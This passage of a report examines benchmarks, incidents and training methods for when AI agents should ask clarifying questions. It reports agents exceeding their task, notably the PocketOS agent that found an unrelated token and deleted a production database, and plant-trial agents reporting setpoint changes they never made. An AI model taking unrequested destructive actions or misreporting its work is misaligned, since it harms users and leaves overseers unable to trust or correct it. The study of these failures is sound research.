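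For each task, the researchers wrote one complete instruction by hand and made 31 variants by swapping phrases. The 32 versions combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of certainty about the target, and two settings for how far harm could reach, for a total of 2,208 prompts across all tasks. The prompts range from naming a single object exactly to using a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit. Within each task, the files, tools and correct action stay the same, so differences in behavior should come from the wording.

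The agents ran in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. It recorded a safe success only if the agent had done the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more. Changing the wrong object counted as a violation, as did using a broader or more destructive command than the task needed.

| Version of the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
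|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Target least certain | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| Action stated in full | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| Action least clear | 58.5% | 29.4% |
| Effects contained | 65.5% | 42.4% |
| Effects on a shared or production system | 64.0% | 43.0% |

Each row averages over the other two variables. The agents did worst by far when the target was least certain. Out of 100 such instructions, they acted on about 60 and got about 5 right. Ji and colleagues conclude from the logs that the agents could use the tools well. The agents picked a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it, without checking that it was the one the user meant. When the target was certain, they handled vague wording about the action much better, presumably because they could guess from the object what someone might want done to it.

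The abstract reports that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, depending on the model and its harness (the software that gives a model tools, context and permissions and runs its actions). Those percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the violation rate ranges from 27.0 to 46.3 percent.

| Model and harness | Acted safely | Acted and crossed a boundary | Asked a question |
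|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted on 83 percent of the prompts and hardly ever asked questions. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only finished tasks.

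Claude Haiku asked often in both of its harnesses, so the tendency to ask seems to depend partly on the model, but the harness also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a rehearsal. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness offers a more obvious way to ask the user a question, though they didn't test this by adding or removing one. The level in tank 2 stays the same in either case, but when the agent stops without asking, nothing on the screen tells the operator why.

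Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in the Codex harness than in OpenCode, but it didn't show better judgment about when to act. Of the runs in which it acted, 68 percent crossed a boundary in the Codex harness, compared with 56 percent in OpenCode. The questions probably prevented some bad guesses, but the model still made many others.

The violation rates may be somewhat too high, because the scoring accepts only one action per task as correct and can penalize a defensible alternative. Two of the three models, Haiku and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, inexpensive versions, and larger models might do better.

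### Why danger doesn't prompt a question

The agents asked more questions as the target became less certain. Ji and colleagues explain this by what the agent can see. If four branches could be "the old one," the agent has a list of candidates, and "Which of these four?" is easy to ask and answer. A warning that the system is in production makes a mistake more serious, but it doesn't give the agent a list of options to ask about. The agent already has an action and an object, so it can write a complete command without asking.

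Vague wording about the action falls in between. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 30 percent of runs when the action was fully stated, in 63 percent at the third of four levels of vagueness, but in 50 percent at the vaguest. The researchers think an extremely vague request gives an agent nothing specific to ask about, so it guesses or stops. They inferred this explanation from the pattern of results and did not test it separately.

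In the earlier rule for asking, an uncertain target lowers p (the chance of a right guess), while a wider reach of harm raises L (the loss from a wrong one). The agents responded far too little to p and hardly at all to L. Some of this is reasonable, because an agent doesn't need to ask about a clear and authorized order to restart a production server. But only 1 of the 16 combinations of action and target clarity was fully clear, so clear orders can't explain much of the weak response to L. The test of L was weaker than the test of p, with two levels instead of four, and L did have a small effect in places. For example, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 47 percent of runs with a wide reach of harm and 42 percent with a narrow one.

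If an operator said "Drain the tank" on a site with several tanks, an AI like this would probably ask which one. It would be much less likely to ask about "Drain tank 2 through line A," because that instruction includes everything the valve command needs. Plant engineers could change that by adding a required field to the command for opening line A, for the name of the person who had confirmed that the vessel was closed. The danger would then show up as missing information, which these agents tend to ask about. Shamseldein's gate for grid studies worked on the same principle.

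### Rules that nobody mentioned

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) varied constraints, which UnderSpecBench did not, and tested newer models. It adapted 48 computer tasks, from setting directory permissions to scheduling meetings, and used seven versions of each. One version was complete. The other six made the goal, the context or the constraints either unclear or absent. "Context" here means the inputs and sources that the agent should use, so it includes what this reference calls the target. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

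The researchers separately scored whether the agent completed the task and whether it complied with the rules in the complete version. A success required both. The last column of the table is an estimate of what the agents' questions would have achieved if someone had answered them.

| What was wrong with the prompt | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
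| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context unclear | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraint unclear | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

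Without a clear goal, the agents mostly left the work unfinished and broke few rules. Without clear context, they also finished less, and they processed about 62 percent more text than with a complete prompt, probably because they were searching for the right source and comparing candidates. When constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73.0, so an operator who looked only at the finished work would have seen almost nothing wrong.

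The scoring held agents to rules they hadn't been given, so the zero in the last row doesn't show that they were reckless. In the scheduling task, the complete prompt forbids opening protected profiles, and the description of one such profile says it contains private account details and isn't needed. The version with the missing constraint removes the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful." An agent that opened the profile was doing what the prompt suggested, and a careful person might well have done the same.

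The version with unclear constraints is a somewhat fairer test. Its instructions forbid clearly secret material and leave the agent to decide whether the profile is needed, although the tool's description still makes the profile sound like part of the job. Agents complied in under half of those runs and asked in about 1 in 17. Neither version tests how an agent responds to visible evidence of danger, such as an open log entry. But both support the concern that an agent can finish a job without noticing that a constraint is missing.

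Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. All other runs kept their real results. When a goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs. Most of those runs had failed, but the same agents usually succeeded with the full prompt, so the estimated success rate rises from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. When a constraint was missing, agents asked in only 4.9 percent of runs. The matching complete runs succeeded 64.8 percent of the time, so the estimated success rate rises from zero to only 3.2 percent. If the agents had asked every time, the estimate would have been 76.5 percent.

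The estimate probably overstates how much the agents' questions helped. It assumes that one question recovers everything the prompt left out, even if the agent asked about only part of it, and it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. A real operator might also answer wrongly or too late. Still, the main obstacle for missing constraints was that agents rarely asked, which better answers wouldn't have changed.

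AM-Bench also confirms that how often a model asks depends on its harness, and shows that no single harness makes every model ask more. DeepSeek's larger model asked in 47 percent of incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness and 3 percent in OpenClaw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5 percent) than in OpenClaw (19.4 percent). A plant would therefore have to test the combination of model and harness it means to install. It also shouldn't choose a model by its scores on complete instructions, since the two OpenAI models had the highest success rates with complete prompts and the lowest, on average, with incomplete ones.

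### PocketOS: a guess, a powerful token and a missing undo

Wrong guesses in the two benchmarks harmed nobody. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent made a wrong guess on the live systems of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the accident. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane and Railway each had reasons to put the blame elsewhere, but their accounts agree on most of the facts.

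The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that two sets of credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume with a single command. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

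The instruction didn't cover what to do about a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it apparently knew that its job concerned staging, so it probably hadn't misread the instruction. Instead, it set a goal of its own and acted on a wrong belief about which system the volume served. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That account fits the sequence of events, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its behavior.

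Asking Crane for permission might not have saved the database. The agent believed it was dealing with a staging volume, and Crane could easily have said yes to "May I delete the staging volume to fix the credentials?", though surely not to a request to delete production data. To ask a useful question, the agent would have had to tell Crane what was on the volume and which services used it. Finding that out would have exposed the mistake before anyone needed to answer.

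The agent also had a written rule against destructive commands unless the user requested them. As the agent later quoted it, the rule concerned commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code. Its wording therefore didn't cover deleting a storage volume, though its intent did, and the agent's explanation treated the rule as applying. The rule in the prompt did not prevent the deletion, and other safeguards should have limited the damage.

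One of these was the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses without knowing that it could also delete production data. According to Crane, Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says tokens restricted to a single project did exist, but concedes that the creation process didn't make the choice obvious. With a suitably restricted token, the same bad guess would have produced an error message.

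The other was the ability to recover. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. A Railway employee explains this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support forum thread, to another customer who had lost a volume on April 13. Railway's ordinary backups also disappeared from view along with the volume. Crane fell back on a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

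Railway eventually recovered the data. It keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports that deletions through the programming interface now have the same 48-hour delay as those on the website. The delay does not improve an agent's guesses, but it would have made the consequences of this one minor.

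Similar reports have followed. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server. Like the accident reports on human crews, these stories show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

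### Fourteen runs on a working plant

Joo and Kim tested an AI agent on an air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Several research groups use the plant every day. In eight of the fourteen runs, the agent had to bring the moisture of the air leaving the chamber into a target range. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. Most runs used GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol.

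The researchers told the agent its goal but deliberately didn't tell it which one of the plant's setpoints it was allowed to change, or by how much. It could learn these constraints only from a safety layer, ordinary software that every command had to pass through. The layer checked whether the setpoint was on the permitted list, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed something, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one.

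The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine would have exceeded a limit on the total change, and one was too large a step. Eleven of the fifteen concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. In those cases the agents were following sound general advice, which happened to break an unstated rule. No person was available to answer questions (every ten minutes, a program told the agent to continue), so trying a command to see whether the layer refused it was a sensible way to find the limits, but this is only sensible if such a layer exists. At least one agent learned little from the refusals and kept requesting changes after reaching the limit, until a fifth refusal in a row ended the run.

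The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs, and every setpoint change went through the layer. Their reports were less reliable. In at least four runs, an agent reported changes it had never made. In one of these, the agent issued no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the controller. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took readings in every turn, made unsupported claims in 4 to 19 percent of its factual statements per run, compared with 24 to 68 percent for GLM-5.2. False reports undermine both the read-back and the stated assumption, which are useful only if the operator can believe them. If an AI reports "Draining through line B, now at 70 percent," the operator needs to see the actual valve position and level beside the message.

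Joo and Kim also replayed old incidents from the plant's records to four models. The models could search the operating journal, but did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. When the researchers put the relevant journal entry in the prompt, the models did use it, and on one incident their average score rose from 0.64 to 0.92. An AI could therefore fill many gaps in its instructions by reading the maintenance log, but it may not open the log unless someone tells it to. For tank 2, it would be safer for the harness to show the model every open job on the connected equipment before the model can choose a drain line.

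### Do the software results apply to pumps and valves?

UnderSpecBench's percentages almost certainly don't carry over to physical plants. The benchmark switched off confirmation and gave agents no colleagues or site knowledge to help them work out a target, so Ji and colleagues describe it as a stress test, not a forecast of accidents. A plant can restrict an agent to a short list of setpoints, and its interlocks can block some dangerous combinations even when the agent is wrong. Many physical processes are also much slower than the deletion of the PocketOS database, which took nine seconds. In the Korean trial, the air took 15 to 21 minutes to reach the target moisture and the chamber took about an hour to warm up, which leaves an operator time to step in.

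Plants differ from software in other ways that make an agent's work harder. An off-site backup can't undo the flooding of a vessel or harm to a person inside it. A software agent can usually list the branches or files that match a description, but a plant may have no sensor that shows an open hatch. Because some plant processes are slow, an agent may make a second change before the first has had its full effect, which is one reason Joo and Kim's safety layer includes waiting times.

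The reasons behind the software results seem more likely to carry over to plants than the numbers. The explanation for why agents ask "which one?" and not "is this safe?" isn't specific to software, and an instruction to open a valve can sound just as complete as one to delete a file. The type of equipment should matter too. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the intended scope in 14 to 38 percent of runs on tasks that changed a single contained object, such as a project ticket or a build file. They did so in 60 percent of runs on deployment and traffic controls and 77 percent on infrastructure settings, though the paper treats the last figure as a rough trend. UnderSpecBench attributes the difference to shared controls, where a change made for one object affects many others. Plants have many shared controls. Several tanks may drain into one header, and several rooms may depend on one chilled-water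 setpoint. In the simulated four-tank plant of Vyas and colleagues, the weaker model also tended to switch on equipment that the recovery didn't need.

Joo and Kim's agents had incomplete instructions and real equipment, but they had no operator to ask, unlike the AI on the night shift. So the software tests are still the best evidence on how often an agent would ask about line A, and they suggest that it usually wouldn't.

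## How can good asking be measured?

Many tests of AI agents count how often an agent asks questions, but an agent could ask "Shall I start now?" and still drain tank 2 into an open vessel. A useful test would score five things separately.

| What to score | How an AI could fail on tank 2 |
|---|---|
| Does it ask when it should? | It opens line A without mentioning the log |
| Does it stay quiet when it should? | It asks for a level that the procedure gives |
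| Does the question get the missing fact? | It asks "Line A, as usual?" and learns nothing about the vessel |
| Does the question come early enough? | It asks about the vessel after opening the drain |
| Does it use the answer? | The operator says the vessel is open, and it opens line A anyway |

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Suppose a test has 100 instructions, and 20 of them contain a gap that justifies a question. Asking about one of those gaps is a hit, failing to ask is a miss, and asking about any of the other 80 instructions is a false alarm. Four of the 20 gaps concern a vessel that may be open, and the other 16 concern ordinary matters, such as which batch to move first.

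We can weight the errors using the earlier rule for asking. With a reliable operator, the question about line A had a benefit of about 25 and a burden of 2, so missing it loses 23. Suppose missing an ordinary question loses 3 and a false alarm loses 2, the burden of asking.

| System | Hits | Open vessels missed | Ordinary gaps missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
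| A | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 90% | 108 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 28 |
| C | 19 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 21 |
| Never asks | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 80% | 140 |
| Always asks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20% | 160 |

Systems A and B have the same numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, so any score based only on those counts rates them equally. But A misses every open vessel and loses almost four times as much as B. C does slightly better than B with a penalty of 2 per question, but would do worse with a penalty of 4. The system that never asks is still 80 percent accurate, because most of the instructions need no question.

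### Asking when it matters, and only then

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether agents notice gaps, ask good questions and use the answers. The researchers started with 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete, then had GPT-4o shorten each one, removing details such as error messages. To test noticing, they gave agents the full or shortened version at random and checked whether the agents asked anything in their first three turns. The prompts encouraged questions to different degrees, and the strongest described asking as critical to success.

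| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Asked about a complete report | Didn't ask about a shortened report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 74% | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, strong | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Llama and Qwen had almost the same accuracy, though Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen about nothing. Stronger encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 but hurt DeepSeek-v2, which went from missing 31 percent of the shortened reports to missing 94 percent. All these models are now old. The task should also have been fairly easy, because the shortened reports looked very different from the complete ones.

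Ambig-SWE treats every shortened report as needing a question, even if an agent could fill the gap by reading the code. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, instead classed gaps by their effect. They removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks in office work, code repair and the use of connected software tools, then ran agents several times on each variant. They kept 285 variants:

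- 121 were outcome-critical, meaning that every run failed.
- 94 were divergent, meaning that some runs succeeded but the runs ended in different ways.
- 70 were benign, meaning that the agents reliably worked out what was missing.

A benign gap is like the missing level in tank 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less about such gaps. It averaged 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical gaps when its prompt said the user was waiting to help, and 0.22 on benign gaps when its prompt said the user was very busy. Both the type of gap and the prompt changed between these conditions, so the figures don't show how much of the drop came from recognizing harmless gaps.

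Classifying gaps by results could hide a serious danger in a plant. If the vessel on line A were closed in every simulated run, line A would always work. The missing drain line would then count as benign, and a question about the vessel would look unnecessary. The danger can affect the results only if the simulator leaves the vessel open in some runs.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 coding and database tasks containing 1,131 "blockers," which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who gives the exact answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question." The main score, Ask-F1, combines recall (the share of blockers the agent asked about) with precision (the share of its questions that targeted a blocker):

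Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that found four of five blockers by asking 50 questions would have 80 percent recall but 8 percent precision, and its Ask-F1 would be 14.5 percent. The formula therefore penalizes over-asking. But it weights every blocker equally, so systems A and B above would tie at 71 percent.

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had 61 percent recall and 54 percent precision. GPT-5.3-Codex had similar precision but only 14 percent recall. The four models in the main experiment completed 86 to 91 percent of these tasks in at least one of three tries when the prompt contained all the information, and 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask for it.

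Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 as of December 2026, compared with 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of three tries. Agents can hardly complete a task without resolving all its blockers, so the best models must now find most of them. The scores don't measure how many needless questions the models ask. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the testing, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 on the leaderboard but 24 in the original paper.

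### Getting the missing fact and using it

Many of the questions that agents ask can't reveal a missing requirement. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. Of the agents' 609 questions, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 percent weren't about any requirement.

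Agents also differ in how much they learn from each question. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask, Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0, but the two obtained nearly the same amount of new information. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user was unlikely to know. In LHAW's tests with connected software tools, asking raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer than half as many questions as GPT-5.2.

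An agent can ask a good question and still fail to use the answer. In Ambig-SWE, when it could question a user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with complete reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 percent. Users sometimes told Qwen which files to change, but it searched for them anyway. It solved 52 percent of the problems when it had received the file locations and 55 percent when it hadn't. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) accounts for this failure by scoring the share of questions that were right separately from the share that were right and also moved the task forward.

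### Asking early enough

Some gaps become visible only after the work starts. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it had only the task description. Likewise, an AI that asked all its questions before reading the maintenance log would have no reason to ask about the vessel.

In May 2026, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reported an experiment on how long a missing fact stays useful. In 84 of LHAW's variants, the researchers prevented agents from asking questions, then supplied the missing fact during the run in a message that seemed to come from the user. The message came at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions that the same model needed with complete instructions. The experiment used four models and more than 6,000 runs.

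The table shows how often at least one of three tries succeeded. "Input" means the data or resources the agent should use, such as a particular file.

| Missing fact and type of task | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | In the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, software tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, software tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
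| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the software-tool tasks, learning the goal early helped almost as much as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the halfway point. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. According to the abstract, any fact supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never receiving it, but in the code-repair tasks, information about goals, inputs and constraints all helped even when supplied 90 percent of the way through, perhaps because an agent can still rewrite its code. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

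The researchers also let three models choose when to ask in 300 office-work sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider asking at these points too late for questions about goals. But that judgment relies on the software-tool results, because in the office tasks it made no clear difference when a model received a fact about the goal.

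For tank 2, whether the drain is open matters more than how much of the job is done. If the AI opens line A as its second action out of twenty, a question at the 10 percent mark comes too late. A test for industrial plants should therefore measure whether the AI asks before the first action it can't undo and leaves the operator enough time to answer.

### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 Claude Code sessions with real users. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times Claude stopped, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 percent to clarify vague or incomplete requests, and 11 percent to get approval before acting. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations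 to check.

Anthropic takes the results as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect when it stops. Complex tasks probably contain more gaps, so an agent might ask more often on them without being any better at judging its own uncertainty. Nobody recorded which requests needed a question, so the data can't show how often Claude failed to ask a necessary question or asked an unnecessary one.

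When users interrupted Claude, 32 percent of the time it was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of those cases, Claude may have failed to ask a question it should have asked. A plant could collect similar evidence by logging every time an operator corrects the AI, then having someone check whether a question would have prevented the mistake.

### What the tests assume about the user

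The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench always has the answer and is always available. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may also be more cooperative than real users. Other studies have tested simulated users against people on customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. They also found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones.

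Most of these tests also don't penalize an agent for taking up the user's time. Pu and colleagues say this is a limitation of LHAW, though they did test a prompt that described the user as a busy executive. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions instead of 186, and its gain from asking fell from 23.3 to 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measure the load that questions place on the user's attention. Each question counts for one to three units, with more for a question that is hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. Two annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions and, excluding ties, judged the higher-load one more tiring 75 percent of the time. Limiting agents to one, two or three questions per task cut the load by 73, 52 and 36 percent respectively, while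 preserving 49, 71 and 80 percent of the benefit of asking freely. The measure excludes confirmations that a policy requires, and a plant test should likewise exclude mandatory read-backs.

How disruptive a question is also depends on what else the operator is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for notifying the person, getting an answer and waiting. It proves that the best question to answer first depends on all the questions that are waiting, so ranking each agent's question by itself can't always give the best order. A test with one AI and an idle operator would probably underestimate how disruptive questions are for someone as busy as the board operator at Texas City.

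A more basic assumption is that the user has one true intention for the agent to discover. HiL-Bench requires every blocker to have a single, unambiguous answer, which makes scoring reliable but excludes many ordinary gaps in instructions. The operator of tank 2 may never have thought about the drain line, or may change the plan after learning about the vessel. Two competent operators might also choose differently. It seems fairer to judge the AI by whether informed operators would accept what it did than by whether it matched a hidden answer.

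### A test in a control-room simulator

None of these tests covers an operator who is responsible for physical equipment. A plant could build one around a simulator with several tanks, shared drains, working interlocks, a maintenance log and written procedures. The operator would give the same instruction, "Drop the level in tank 2," in four situations to check whether the AI considers more than the wording.

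| Situation | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| Both receiving vessels are closed and hold the same product | Act, and announce the level and the line |
| Both are closed, but a mix-up would spoil a batch | Ask which vessel to use |
| The log shows an open job on line A's vessel | Ask about the vessel, or use line B and say so |
| The log shows the open job, the tank is about to overflow and the operator is away | Shut the inflow, then ask |

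Before the test, experienced operators who know all the facts would list every acceptable action for each scenario. If they disagreed about a scenario, the testers would report its results separately. Using line B would count as a success even if the AI didn't ask a question. When the log shows an open job, the simulator would leave the vessel open in half the runs. Opening line A without checking would count as a miss in all of them, so the AI would get no credit for luck.

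Most runs would need a simulated operator, because people are too slow and expensive for thousands of trials. The simulated operator should sometimes answer late, say "yes" out of habit, give a wrong answer or not reply at all, at rates taken from recordings of real operators. The testers would then repeat a sample of the scenarios with real operators who are also looking after two other units. They would time these operators' responses to unrelated alarms, with and without the AI's questions, to measure directly how much the questions distract them.

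The simulator would record all five measures:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Asks when it should | Share of gaps on which the AI neither asked nor took another acceptable action, with possible injuries listed separately |
| Stays quiet when it should | Needless questions per hour |
| Gets the missing fact | Whether a correct answer to the question would settle what to do |
| Asks early enough | Time between the question and the first action that the AI can't undo |
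| Uses the answer | Valve positions after the reply, including when the reply contradicts the log |

The plant's managers would set the harm weights before seeing any results, and the testers would publish the raw counts beside the weighted loss. The testers should also run the same scenarios with a human crew, an AI that never asks, an AI that always asks, and a simple gate that requires a drain line and a confirmed vessel status. If the AI being tested did no better than the gate, the plant could use the gate instead.

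Testers need to run the dangerous situations far more often than they occur on a normal night. The roughly 750 error-free decisions calculated earlier would have to be independent, so repeating one scenario 750 times wouldn't be enough. The testers would have to vary the tanks, log entries and wording. They should also keep some scenarios secret, so that a developer can't train an AI on the exact cases used to decide whether it may open a valve.

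## How can a model be trained to ask at the right time?

A plant could use a test like this to compare AI systems. A developer would also want to train a model to do better on it, which means undoing some habits that ordinary training creates. Since 2024, researchers have tried rewarding models for asking good questions, mostly in question answering and simulated customer service. Others leave the model unchanged and add a component or a prompt that controls when it asks.

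### Why ordinary training favors guessing

When a user leaves out a value that a software tool needs, AI agents tend to make one up. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Juluan and colleagues (2025) attribute this error to the first stage of training, when language models learn to predict the next word of existing text.

Many developers then have raters compare possible replies and train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The raters usually see the conversation so far and judge only the next reply. "Draining tank 2 to 60 percent through line A" looks like finished work, while "Is the vessel on line A closed up?" looks like no progress. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that raters therefore favor complete answers that presume too much. This fits earlier research, cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken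 and colleagues, 2024), that linked training on human preferences to fewer follow-up questions.

Developers may also reward agents for completing tasks. If every training task comes with full instructions, a question can only waste a turn. Even when questions would help, rewarding the result may not teach a model to ask them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) rewarded one model only for correct final answers and gave it a simulated user who would answer its questions. After this training, the model asked questions on only 8.7 percent of the ambiguous queries. It had never asked any before the training, so it probably had few chances to discover that asking helped.

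### Judging a question by what follows

One remedy is to judge a clarifying question after the conversation has continued. Zhang and colleagues tried this on factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have different right answers depending on what the person meant. For each Google question, the model proposed a direct answer and six clarifying questions. Simulated users, one for each possible meaning, replied to the clarifying questions and then received answers. The researchers ranked the options by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, and a direct answer won any tie.

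Suppose 7 out of 10 operators who say "Drop the level in tank 2" want line A opened. Opening line A satisfies seven, and asking which line they want satisfies all ten, so the model learns to ask. If all ten want line A, both responses satisfy everyone, and the model learns to act without asking.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions. On a 100-point measure of how well answers matched what users wanted, models that answered directly scored 21 to 25. Models that always asked a clarifying question first scored 28 to 31 if the clarifying questions in their training had been ranked using a reward based on single replies, and 33 to 37 if they had been ranked using the answers that came later.

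Learning when to ask was much harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so 56 percent of the time. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7 percent of cases, compared with 52.1 percent expected from asking at random at the same rate. Only the tie rule discourages asking in this method. The method therefore ranks a question that helps one user in a hundred above an answer that suits the other 99, which is right for an open vessel but excessive for a minor preference.

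STaR-GATE trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak. The dataset had 25,500 combinations of a request and an invented persona, each with an ideal answer written by GPT-4, which could see the persona. For each training combination, the model held ten conversations with a simulated user. Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable and trained the model on it. After two rounds of this, the new model's answers were preferred to the original's on 72 percent of tasks.

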